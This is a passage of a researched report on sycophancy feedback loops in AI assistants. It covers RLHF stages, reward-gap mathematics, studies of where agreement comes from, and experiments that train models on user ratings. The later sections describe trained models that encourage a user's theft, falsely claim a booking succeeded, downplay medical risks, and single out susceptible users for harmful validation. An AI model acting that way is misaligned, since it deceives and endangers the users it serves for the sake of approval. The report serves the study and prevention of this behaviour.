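# Detecting and Interrupting Sycophancy Feedback Loops in AI Assistants

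## How user approval shapes an AI assistant

The makers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train them partly on human judgements of which answers are better, and decide which versions to release partly on how users react. Both practices make the assistants more useful. But people often approve of answers that agree with them, so an assistant shaped by approval can become more agreeable and less truthful. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Users' reactions to the more agreeable assistant then influence the next version, so the effect can build on itself.

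### From raw text to an assistant

Every AI assistant is built on a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers adjust the model until it can predict a vast body of writing well. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the writing used for Claude Opus 5 was a mix of public web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models. A model at this stage, called a base model, has learned a great deal but does not yet answer users. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar year 2009.

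Developers next fine-tune the model on questions paired with good replies, from which it learns the form of a reply. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used roughly 13,000 such examples from human annotators, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Current systems often train on millions of examples, some of them synthetic.

In the first two stages, the model only learns to copy. Approval enters at the third stage because, for most requests, nobody can write down the best answer, but almost anyone can look at two answers and pick one. Developers collect many such choices, typically from paid crowd-workers, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. The reward model can then score answers that no person has read. In the fourth stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes several answers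 to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The third and fourth stages together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the same kind of comparisons. The best-known way to do this is Direct Preference Optimization.

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Lambert describes training runs in which the reward score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Lambert considers some of this unavoidable in RLHF and lists pandering to the user among its early signs.

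Approval is now one of several rewards used to train assistants. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company's reward signals assess: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. In mathematics and programming, a checker can often determine whether an answer is right, and Lambert writes that much of the recent innovation has been in training that uses such checks. Anthropic aims its later training at the values in a written constitution, but still has workers choose between answers. Human preference probably matters most where no checker exists, such as in advice, comments on a draft or help with a quarrel at home.

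When an assistant is trained on several rewards, their relative weights can affect whether it learns to correct users or agree with them. Suppose a user is sure that the Berlin Wall fell in 1987 (it fell in 1989). In this invented example, an answer that corrects the user scores 1 for accuracy and 0.2 for user approval, while an answer that agrees scores 0 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80% of the weight, the correction scores higher overall, 0.84 to 0.18. If approval carries 60%, the agreeing answer scores higher, 0.54 to 0.52. Changing a weight, or adding a new approval signal that dilutes the old ones, can therefore reward agreement even if nobody decided that accuracy should matter less.

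That new signal may well come from user feedback, meaning signals such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the people using an assistant, as opposed to the judgements of paid raters. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a study that academic researchers ran with eBay, examined 32 generative-AI products that ask for such feedback. It appeals to companies because it is cheap and plentiful, and because it comes from people with real tasks, who may represent the public better than trained annotators do. But a thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't record the user's reason for giving it, a limitation Frik and colleagues note in the binary choices common in RLHF. A company receives the same thumbs-up from a user who has learned the right date as from one who is pleased to be told, wrongly, that 1987 was right.

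### What counts as sycophancy

In an AI assistant, sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or sound judgement support. In everyday use, the word also suggests a motive. The dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) mostly describe insincere flattery of powerful people by someone who hopes to gain from it. AI researchers have largely dropped the motive. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) still described a model that "seeks human approval in unwanted ways", but *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) treats sycophancy as a pattern in the output and assumes no intent, because intent can't be observed in most studies.

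An assistant can be sycophantic about facts. For example, a user writes that the Berlin Wall came down in 1987 and asks for help with a speech about it, and the assistant confirms the wrong date and drafts the speech around it. Sometimes the assistant answers correctly at first, then gives in when the user objects. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 named China as the largest rice producer of 2020. When the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it apologised and switched to India.

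Social sycophancy concerns the user's conduct, feelings or self-image, where there may be no single correct answer to check against. It can occur without any false statement. Suppose a user's partner forgot to collect them from the station. The user drafts a message calling the partner worthless and saying that nobody else would put up with them, then asks the assistant whether it is fair. The assistant calls the message honest and praises the user for setting a boundary.

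To tell such cases from ordinary good manners, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a rule with three conditions:

1. The user gives a cue, meaning a stated or implied belief, preference or view of themselves.
2. The answer moves towards that cue.
3. The move makes the answer worse as a guide to what is true or sensible, for instance because it leaves a premise unexamined, drops a needed correction or omits a relevant alternative.

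All three conditions must hold. The approving reply about the partner meets them because the user plainly hoped to hear that the message was fair, the assistant said so, and it left out the obvious point that the message would hurt someone over a missed lift. A reply that began "that sounds like a miserable evening" and then advised against sending the message would be courtesy, because it fails the third condition. Agreeing with a user who gives the year as 1989 also fails that condition, as does changing an answer after the user produces good evidence.

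A wrong answer is sycophantic only if the assistant is deferring to the user. If the user hasn't suggested a date and the assistant wrongly answers 1987, it isn't deferring to anybody. When the assistant repeats a user's mistake, a single transcript may not show whether it was deferring, because the model might have made the same mistake anyway. The cleanest check is to ask again without the user's suggestion. Sharma and colleagues ran a similar check with poems. They first confirmed that each assistant could name the true poet, then asked for an analysis while crediting the poem to someone else. The assistants, all models from 2023, frequently went along with the wrong name. One discussed John Donne's "Song" as Sylvia Plath's when the user did, even though it could identify the poem as Donne's, so ignorance can't explain the error.

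The rule from Li and colleagues is a proposal piloted on only 48 items, and its third condition is open to dispute. Of the 106 experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed about specific behaviours. When they rated 24 of these, the reliability of any one expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They came closest to consensus on cases where the assistant agreed with a user's claims and opinions, either outright or by choosing evidence to suit. They were more divided about behaviour towards the user as a person. On a scale from −3 to +3, unwarranted praise averaged 1.74 and deferential language 0.21, close to neutral.

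Praise and agreement are also separate behaviors. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that a model can call an argument brilliant and still reject its conclusion, or accept the conclusion without praising the argument. A fix for one behavior may therefore leave the other in place. According to *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), whether social sycophancy is wrong at all depends on context, while giving up a correct answer is wrong regardless of context. For example, someone grieving may need comfort more than critique.

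An assistant can also fail in the opposite direction. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but produced slightly more of what the company calls "wet blanket" responses, which discourage, dismiss or moralise too much. A developer who only reduces agreement will get more of these responses. The aim is an answer that doesn't shift toward or against what the user wants to hear, which is harder to measure than how often the assistant agrees.

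### Three approval loops

Among the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 88.7% agreed that RLHF, or preference learning more broadly, is the main cause of sycophancy. Preference learning can have this effect without a feedback loop. If raters favour agreement by a fixed margin and a company trains on their choices once, the model becomes more agreeable by some fixed amount and then stops changing. In an approval loop, the assistant's output also alters the next input. This happens in at least three places, at different speeds and under the control of different people.

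**The training loop** runs through the ratings. People rate answers, the ratings change the model, and the changed model writes the answers that people rate next. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, followed most of one turn of it. They fine-tuned a small open model on ratings that people around the world had given two years earlier, then brought back 530 of those people, from 52 countries, to talk to the tuned and untuned models without knowing which was which. A language model graded the conversations. The tuned models scored half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale. Participants in turn rewarded it: with answer length and three other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy went with 2.25 more points out of 100 in their ratings. (Specific, concrete answers earned about twice as much, so flattery was far from the only thing people liked.)

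Kirk and colleagues call this an amplification-reward cycle. They did not train another model on the new ratings, so the cycle's second round is an inference, though a small one. They also describe a less obvious mechanism, in which traits that training suppresses become rarer in later training data. If the assistant seldom corrects anyone, raters have few chances to prefer a correction.

The people who choose the reward signals and set their weights can interrupt this loop. Raters and users are badly placed to do so because each of them gives an honest verdict on one answer, and the problem is visible only when many verdicts are combined.

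**The conversation loop** can occur without any retraining. The assistant agrees, the user grows surer or warmer and asks for more of the same, and the next answer responds to that. Kirk and colleagues tested for this loop by scoring both users and models for sycophancy at each turn. They counted users as sycophantic if they praised the assistant unduly, agreed with it too readily, or fished for validation. A more sycophantic answer predicted a more sycophantic user on the next turn (a coefficient of 0.057), and a more sycophantic user predicted a more sycophantic answer (0.151). Both effects were statistically solid but small. Multiplied together, they imply that one full loop returns less than 1% of the original increase in sycophancy, leaving aside each side's tendency to carry on as before. This suggests that the loop is weak in everyday use, but the study used short chats with paid participants,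 about 90% of whom got the lowest possible sycophancy score, so we can infer little from it about a distressed person hundreds of messages into a conversation.

When Kirk and colleagues replaced the people with a language model that simulated them, the second link changed sign, and the assistant became less sycophantic as the simulated user became more so. A researcher who tests with simulated users of this kind could therefore conclude that the loop dampens itself when, with real people, it reinforces itself.

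Users can break the conversation loop by asking for the case against their view or by closing the window, but the loop works by making them less inclined to do either. The company operating the assistant can also intervene by watching for the pattern during the conversation and changing what the assistant does next.

**The product loop** operates through decisions about which version to release. Before releasing an update, OpenAI tries it on a small share of users in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, and usage patterns. A version that users like or return to more often is more likely to be released. Users then get used to it and judge the next candidate against it, so a franker successor has to win over people accustomed to a more agreeable assistant.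 Selection alone can make an assistant more agreeable, even if no one trained it to be. Outsiders see little of this loop because companies rarely publish their A/B results. The clearest public case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI released and withdrew within days. Whoever approves releases can interrupt the loop by rejecting a version that users like.

The three loops overlap. A single thumbs-up may serve both as a reward in training and as evidence in favour of a release, and it may come from a user the assistant has been agreeing with for the past half-hour. Removing thumbs data from the rewards therefore blocks only one of several ways that approval can shape the assistant. The loop within a conversation can repeat every few seconds, while loops that depend on model updates are slower. By OpenAI's count, GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year.

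Those differences set the order of work for anyone running a product. Diagnosis comes first, because the remedy depends on which loop is active and what rewards agreement. Next, the team tests each candidate model before release and monitors the released one in use, where people behave in ways that no test set covers. It uses the findings to correct the training signal. Correction is slow, so the operator also needs ways to intervene while a conversation is getting worse. If the released version is itself the problem, the company has to roll it back. Enforcement comes last and is the least settled part, since any of these steps may require a company to act against the version its users prefer.

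## Why training on approval increases agreement

Training on approval can make an assistant more agreeable only if agreement tends to win approval. Sharma and colleagues tested whether it does, using the comparisons that reward models learn from, and found a real but fairly weak preference for agreement. Most later work on the question starts from their results. Even a weak preference can change an assistant a good deal, but seeing how requires working through the mathematics of training.

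### What raters reward

Anthropic's public hh-rlhf dataset records which of two answers crowd-workers chose as more helpful. Sharma and colleagues sampled 15,000 pairs and had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts an either-or outcome, to see which features went with being chosen. It predicted the crowd-worker's choice in 71.3% of the pairs not used to fit it. A reward model with 52 billion parameters was right about 72% of the time on the same kind of data, so the 23 features seem to cover most of what such a model can learn from it.

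Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of which answer was preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points when the others were equal, and truthfulness also raised that chance. Agreement remained among the strongest predictors in reruns that left out parts of the data or single features, though an authoritative tone ranked higher in some of them.

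A regression of this kind provides little evidence about what happens when agreement and truth conflict outright. To test this, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that diamonds form from coal, and had a model write persuasive paragraphs supporting each one. They kept the best of 4,096 attempts, so the false answers were far more convincing than an ordinary assistant's would be. The reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction ("I don't think that's right") for 95% of the misconceptions. That figure is limited evidence of a preference for falsehood, because it comes from comparing a full paragraph with one sentence. When the correction also explained the error, it usually scored higher than the falsehood. But in the hardest of eight difficulty groups, the falsehood still scored higher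 45% of the time.

Five crowd-workers then compared each persuasive falsehood with an explained correction, without looking anything up. Over 1,330 judgements, they usually chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. More ratings from the same kind of people would therefore not fully fix the reward model.

Sharma and colleagues also measured the effect of these errors. They sampled 4,096 answers for each misconception from a model instructed to deceive, then used the reward model to select the highest-scoring one (best-of-N selection). On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers still supported the falsehood. Choosing a truthful answer whenever one was available would have reduced that share to about 25%.

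Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, but the regression did not separate prompts where the user was right from prompts where the user was wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) makes this distinction. It used a language model to grade how far each answer in three public datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

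| | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowd-workers playing the user | Users of a public site that compares models | Annotators in five countries |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues take as evidence against the simple explanation that raters like flattery. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is a large exception. They also point out that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded whether or not a claim is valid. They did not test this by training a model on these datasets.

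### From reward to behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, take the reward as given and derive what training does with it. In the standard set-up, training raises the reward while a penalty keeps the assistant close to a fixed earlier version, the base model. For each prompt, it looks for the answer probabilities that maximise

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the base model.

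The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they diverge. The number β sets the optimisation pressure: the larger it is, the less the penalty counts and the harder training pushes towards high-reward answers. This problem has an exact solution:

new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z,

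where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user asserts something false, and the base model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. Agreeing answers get a reward of 1, correcting answers get 0, and β is 1. Since exp(1) is about 2.718 and exp(0) is 1, agreement has a weight of 0.30 × 2.718 = 0.815 and correction has a weight of 0.70. The weights sum to Z = 1.515, so one round of training raises the rate of agreement from 30% to 0.815 ÷ 1.515, or about 54%.

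Real answers earn many different rewards, so Shapira and colleagues prove a general version. For any behaviour that one can score in an answer,

change in the behaviour = covariance(behaviour, exp(β × reward)) ÷ Z,

with the covariance taken over the base model's own answers to the prompt. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Agreement therefore rises exactly when the agreeing answers tend to carry the larger weights. (In the example the covariance is 0.361, and dividing by 1.515 gives the same rise of 24 points.) Nobody has to intend the result. Agreement can rise because the reward favours confidence or warmth, if the base model's agreeing answers happen to be the confident or warm ones.

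When the optimisation pressure is low, the condition becomes simpler. Take the average reward of the answers that agree with the user's false belief and subtract the average reward of the answers that correct it. This difference is the reward gap. If p is the base model's chance of agreeing, then

change in agreement ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × reward gap.

Training raises agreement if the gap is positive and lowers it if the gap is negative. A developer can estimate the gap before training by scoring some answers of each kind.

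The approximation can fail under strong pressure, because the exponential gives very large weight to rare answers with very high rewards. Suppose one correction in a hundred is excellent and earns 4, while the other corrections earn 0 and every agreeing answer earns 1. Agreeing answers still earn 0.96 more on average. With β at 1, agreement rises from 30% to 43%, but with β at 2, the rare excellent corrections dominate and agreement falls to 9%. Similarly, a few flattering answers with very high rewards can raise agreement even when the average gap is negative. The sign of the average gap therefore may not predict whether strong training pressure will raise or lower agreement.

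The factor p × (1 − p) explains why training on approval has little effect on a base model that is confident in the facts. When the base model almost never produces an agreeing answer, the reward has very little to amplify. The factor is 0.21 at 30% agreement but about 0.01 at 1%, so the round of training that raised agreement from 30% to 54% raises it from 1% to only 2.7%.

But this protection depends on how confident the model remains after the user speaks. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured how firmly 13 open models held their correct answers to multiple-choice questions. When the question included a user's wrong suggestion, the models seldom changed their answers on the fifth of questions where they were firmest. When the user made the same suggestion after the model had answered, most of the trained assistants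 gave up firm answers nearly as readily as shaky ones. Every trained version of OLMo 2, an open model from 2024, gave up all of its firmest answers. In the formula, p reflects the whole conversation so far, so a model can be nearly certain of a date when first asked and still have a large p after one objection.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

The reward itself comes from people's choices. Reward models usually learn it through the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

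chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training a reward model reverses this calculation by finding the scores that best explain which answers won. A win rate P corresponds to a lead of log(P ÷ (1 − P)), known as the log-odds. If raters pick the agreeing answer over the correction 73% of the time, a reward model would therefore learn the reward of 1 for agreement used in the worked example.

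Shapira and colleagues look only at mixed pairs, which set an agreeing answer against a correcting one, because comparisons between two agreeing answers or two corrections give the reward model no information about which group to favour. For each mixed pair, they convert the agreeing answer's chance of winning into log-odds, then average over all the pairs to get the mixed-pair bias statistic. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, this statistic equals the reward gap, because each pair's log-odds are the difference between the two answers' scores, and averaging those differences gives the gap between the average scores of the agreeing and correcting answers.

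Training on approval can reduce agreement even when raters prefer agreeing answers most of the time, because the reward gap is an average of log-odds, which also depend on how decisively an answer wins or loses. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mildly appealing and beat a correction 60% of the time, for log-odds of 0.41. The tenth is grotesque flattery and wins only 1% of the time, for log-odds of −4.6. Agreement wins 54% of all the comparisons, but the average reward gap is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09, so gentle training on these choices would make the model slightly less agreeable.

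Shapira and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for a majority of any size. In practice it probably matters only for slim ones. If 95% of the agreeing answers each won nine times in ten, the other 5% would have to win less than once in a billion billion comparisons to cancel them out, and tired or careless raters would pick them by mistake more often than that. Near an even split, a reversal can also favour agreement, because a few landslide wins can produce a positive reward gap even when most raters favour the correction. The margins that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report are based on the number of wins, not how decisive they were, so they can't simply be treated as a reward gap.

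The bias is towards whatever the user believes, so a dataset can contain it without leaning to either side of a debate. Suppose raters reward agreement both with a user who calls climate change a hoax and with one who exaggerates it. Agreeing responses can then score higher than disagreeing ones on both kinds of prompt, so collecting equal numbers of each will not remove the bias.

Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Some raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that pattern. Shapira and colleagues show that a positive statistic still guarantees a positive gap if it is large enough to outweigh the error in the fit. This threshold can be high. If no comparison is more lopsided than 90 to 10 and the fitted probabilities are off by 5 percentage points on average, the statistic has to exceed about 0.56, which corresponds to raters choosing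 agreement roughly 64% of the time.

### Three rounds of training

Shapira and colleagues analyse a single round of training with a fixed base model, but companies train repeatedly. According to the paper's formula, the result of repeated training depends heavily on which model the penalty measures distance from in each new round.

The odds of agreement are the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of correcting, so 30% agreement gives odds of 0.43. With a reward gap of 1 and β of 1, one round of training multiplies the odds by 2.718. If the second and third rounds each use the previous round's result as their base model, each multiplies the odds by 2.718 again. If every round instead measures distance from the original model, the multiplier always applies to the original 0.43.

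| | Base is the latest model | Base is always the original |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% |
| After round 1 | 54% | 54% |
| After round 2 | 76% | 76% falls back to 54% |
| After round 3 | 90% | 54% |

With the original model as the fixed base, agreement is 54% after every round. The 76% in the right-hand column is what round 2 would have reached without this anchor. The anchored formula depends on the original probabilities and the current reward, not on the previous round's model, so the effect can't accumulate. Without the anchor, three rounds at β = 1 give the same result as one round at β = 3. A company that uses each round's model as the next base is therefore effectively raising the optimisation pressure each time, even if its settings never change.

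Moving the base also weakens the protection that confidence provides. A model that agrees with a false claim 1% of the time does so 2.7% of the time after one round and 60% of the time after five rounds if the base moves each round.

Anchoring stops accumulation only while the reward stays the same. If people get used to an agreeable assistant and their ratings widen the gap from 1 to 2, an anchored round takes agreement from 30% to 76%, as two unanchored rounds would have. The penalty also applies equally to all changes, so anchoring to an old model holds back improvements the company wants to keep.

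### Testing the prediction

The theorems describe idealised training, in which the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons and can represent any pattern of scores, and training finds the exact optimum for every prompt separately. The step from raters' choices to behaviour also assumes low optimisation pressure. Real reward models learn from limited data, and a real assistant uses the same parameters for every prompt. Shapira and colleagues accept that these differences could alter the predicted effect, so they looked for it in working models.

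They took factual questions in which a user suggests an answer or disputes the assistant's, and generated 128 answers to each, 64 under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. The answers generated to support the user had the higher average score (a positive reward gap) on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, a similar share for all three models.

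The reward therefore favoured correction on most prompts. The 30 to 40% figure is also rough. The two instructions probably produced differences in tone as well as content, and the researchers did not control for length or for how encouraging the answers sounded, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for cheerful prose. One of the prompts they display asks for the assistant's favourite colour, where agreeing with the user's guess does not make the answer less accurate. Companies' own reward models are also often much larger than these.

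Next they tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap, took ordinary answers from a different model and applied best-of-N selection. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one, as the theory predicts. This is partly true by construction, since the reward model that defined the gap also did the selecting. The more informative part is that a gap measured on one model's staged answers carried over to another model's unprompted ones. They also compared a single pair of models before and after reinforcement learning, and the later one was more sycophantic. (The same paper derives a penalty on agreement that would cancel the increase, but does not test it.)

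In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that when they selected answers with Claude 2's reward model, the assistant adopted fewer of its users' wrong answers and misattributions. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the assistant more often gave users biased feedback and repeated their misattributions. These mixed results are unsurprising if the same reward can have a positive gap on some prompts and a negative gap on others.

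Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how sycophancy grew during training, using a language model in place of human raters. The model graded answers for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, following rubrics that another model had written. Nobody had mentioned sycophancy, yet the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on rubrics that favoured each of 20 qualities and on rubrics that favoured its opposite. After 10 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than the second. The difference rose to 1.66 points after 500 steps and 2.95 after 1,000. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked qualities likely to produce it; with randomly chosen ones, it went in both directions. Still, it shows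 that replacing human raters with a model does not remove the problem if the model's instructions favour agreement.

### How much agreement comes before the ratings

The formula multiplies the agreement the base model already has but doesn't explain where the first 30% comes from. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the source in SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three families of small open models with released versions from each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on each family. In all nine comparisons, the version trained only on example replies scored at least 92% as high as the version that had also gone through preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

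Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, which seems right for these models. It is harder to say how much human approval contributes, because many of the example replies were written by larger assistants that had been through preference training themselves. The small models may have picked up a tendency to agree that began with the larger assistants' raters. Yang and colleagues also found that, in all three model families, the preferred answers activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected answers did. So the preference data do seem to push towards agreement, even where the overall score barely changes.

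Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in one of the same models. They asked OLMo 3 questions that it could answer correctly, then told it that it was wrong. It gave up the correct answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards. In Yang and colleagues' most similar test, the same training stage raised the rate by only 3.3 points, from 60.5%. The two teams used different questions and objections, which may explain much of the difference. Both found that Tülu 3 became somewhat less likely to give way after preference training.

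The jump in OLMo 3 came from the way its developers labelled nearly half of the comparisons. They marked the answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as preferred and the answer from a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, as rejected, without asking anyone to choose, because they assumed the large model writes better. The large model also gives way to users 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels on these pairs and trained again, the rate fell to 0.6%. Yet they found no example in the data of an assistant caving in to a user, and the tendency had passed from Qwen3-32B to OLMo 3 through answers that looked neutral.

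The covariance result is consistent with this, because the formula does not depend on why high-reward answers and agreement go together. But an audit of mixed pairs would probably have missed it, since the data contained so little open agreement to count. To catch this kind of transfer, a developer has to test the trained model as well as read the data.

Yao and colleagues suggest that studies of the training stages disagree because they often measure different behaviours. The models they tested tended to follow a claim stated in the question even before any training as an assistant, but rarely gave way to a bare objection until they had learned from example replies. Preference training then made giving way less common in Tülu 3 and more common in OLMo 2. These results support a narrower claim than most experts accept: training on approval amplifies agreement when the reward favours it, but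 much of the agreement can exist beforehand, and some training recipes reduce it.

### Raters who wrote the prompt

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why a rater might favour agreement with a false belief. An agreeing answer may feel kinder, even to someone who does not share the belief, or the rater may hold the same misconception and think the agreeing answer is correct. If shared misconceptions are common, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they are the most likely to hold the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that these ratings produce more sycophantic reward models than ratings from independent people, but they have not tested this.

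The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts. The crowd-workers in the misconception experiment judged statements attributed to somebody else, and they usually chose the truth. Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on answers in their own conversations, had by far the largest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. But hh-rlhf had the larger preference overall, and the datasets differ in topics, models and instructions as well as in who rated the answers. A proper test would have the author of each prompt and an independent rater rate the same pairs of answers, then compare the two reward gaps. The result would matter a good deal to any company that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since nearly all of those ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt.

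## What models learn when users' ratings are the reward

Users' ratings are cheap and plentiful, and a model that earns better ones will probably keep more customers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) also argue for using them on principle, because paid raters follow researchers' guidelines, which may not match what ordinary users want.

But users can reward the wrong thing. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give four reasons. Users like answers that support what they already think. They rate answers straight away, before the effects of bad advice show. They see only part of what the assistant did, so someone who asks it to reserve a table can't tell that the booking software returned an error. And a few users rate dishonestly to push the model towards behaviour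 its makers don't want.

Paid raters share some of these weaknesses, but an assistant usually has no information about the rater who will score it, so it earns a reward only for tricks that work on the average rater. When users give the ratings, the assistant may be able to draw on a long conversation and a stored profile, so it can also earn a reward for tricks that work on one kind of person.

### Training on simulated thumbs

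Williams and colleagues tested what a model would learn from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training, and had another model write about 128,000 opening situations. In each training round, the model held a batch of conversations with simulated users. A second language model rated each conversation from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The top sixteenth counted as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.

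The model then trained on those examples with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes answers labelled good more likely and answers labelled bad less likely. KTO suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because it doesn't need two answers to the same prompt, and a user normally sees and rates only one. The next round began with the updated model.

The experiment had four settings. In the therapy setting, users described a temptation such as gambling, theft or drug use and gave high ratings to answers that encouraged it, so the model learned to encourage it. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was considering stealing medicine from work to sell. The trained model called her plan clever and told her, "you're just borrowing against your future winnings". In the politics setting, users asked for the assistant's opinion in words that revealed their own. The model was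 already fairly sycophantic in this setting before training, and afterwards it endorsed even the most extreme views, including a defence of political violence.

In the other two settings, the model did more than agree with users. In one, the booking software always failed, and users tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. The trained model created false beliefs rather than confirming ones users already held. It told one couple that it had reserved a table for their anniversary when it hadn't. In other conversations it questioned whether the user should make the trip at all, or asked for more details as if nothing had failed.

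In the advice setting, users were undecided about doing something risky. The simulation assumed that those who went ahead would enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation higher. The model learned to leave out the dangers, which made users more likely to go ahead. It suggested to a transplant patient that missing one dose of an immunosuppressant wouldn't make a huge difference.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. This surprised the researchers because the original model had behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations, and KTO can only reinforce what the model produces. But each round started from the last round's model, so small shifts could accumulate, much as they do in theory when the base model changes. The result doesn't seem specific to KTO or Llama. A simpler method that trained only on the best conversations gave similar results more slowly,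 and harmful strategies also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues also asked the trained models to write out their reasoning before answering. A few passages contained explicit plans to exploit the user, but far more often the reasoning described the harmful advice as good for the user. The prompt was extreme and repeatedly pressed the model for the root of its motives, so these passages may not reflect how it would reason without such a prompt. Still, a developer who searched a model's reasoning for signs of bad intent might find very little.

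### Two users in a hundred

Most people probably wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction, so Williams and colleagues split the therapy users into two groups. Susceptible users gave high ratings to validation, while the others preferred answers that were kind but set limits. A short profile described each user's character, standing in for an assistant's memory of earlier conversations. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to give them harmful answers while treating the rest appropriately.

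The researchers illustrate this with two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who has shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. Both versions send the same message, and their profiles differ only in two character traits. When the profile described him as open to feedback, the trained model praised him for recognising the harm and offered to explore its causes. When it described him as believing that the chatbot's advice is infallible, the same model blamed his staff and family and told him his wife should be more submissive.

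Training on users' ratings can make a model more encouraging towards a small minority even when most users prefer caution. Suppose 2% of users rate encouraging answers 1 point higher than cautious ones, and everyone else rates them 1 point lower. In the idealised theory, training works on each prompt separately, and the prompt includes the user's profile, so training raises encouragement for the 2% and lowers it for the rest. This happens even though the average gap, 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, favours caution. A real model needs enough examples to learn the difference, but a product that collects a million ratings would get about 20,000 from a group of that size.

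How well this works depends on how easily the model can tell the groups apart. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, Williams and colleagues varied the clues:

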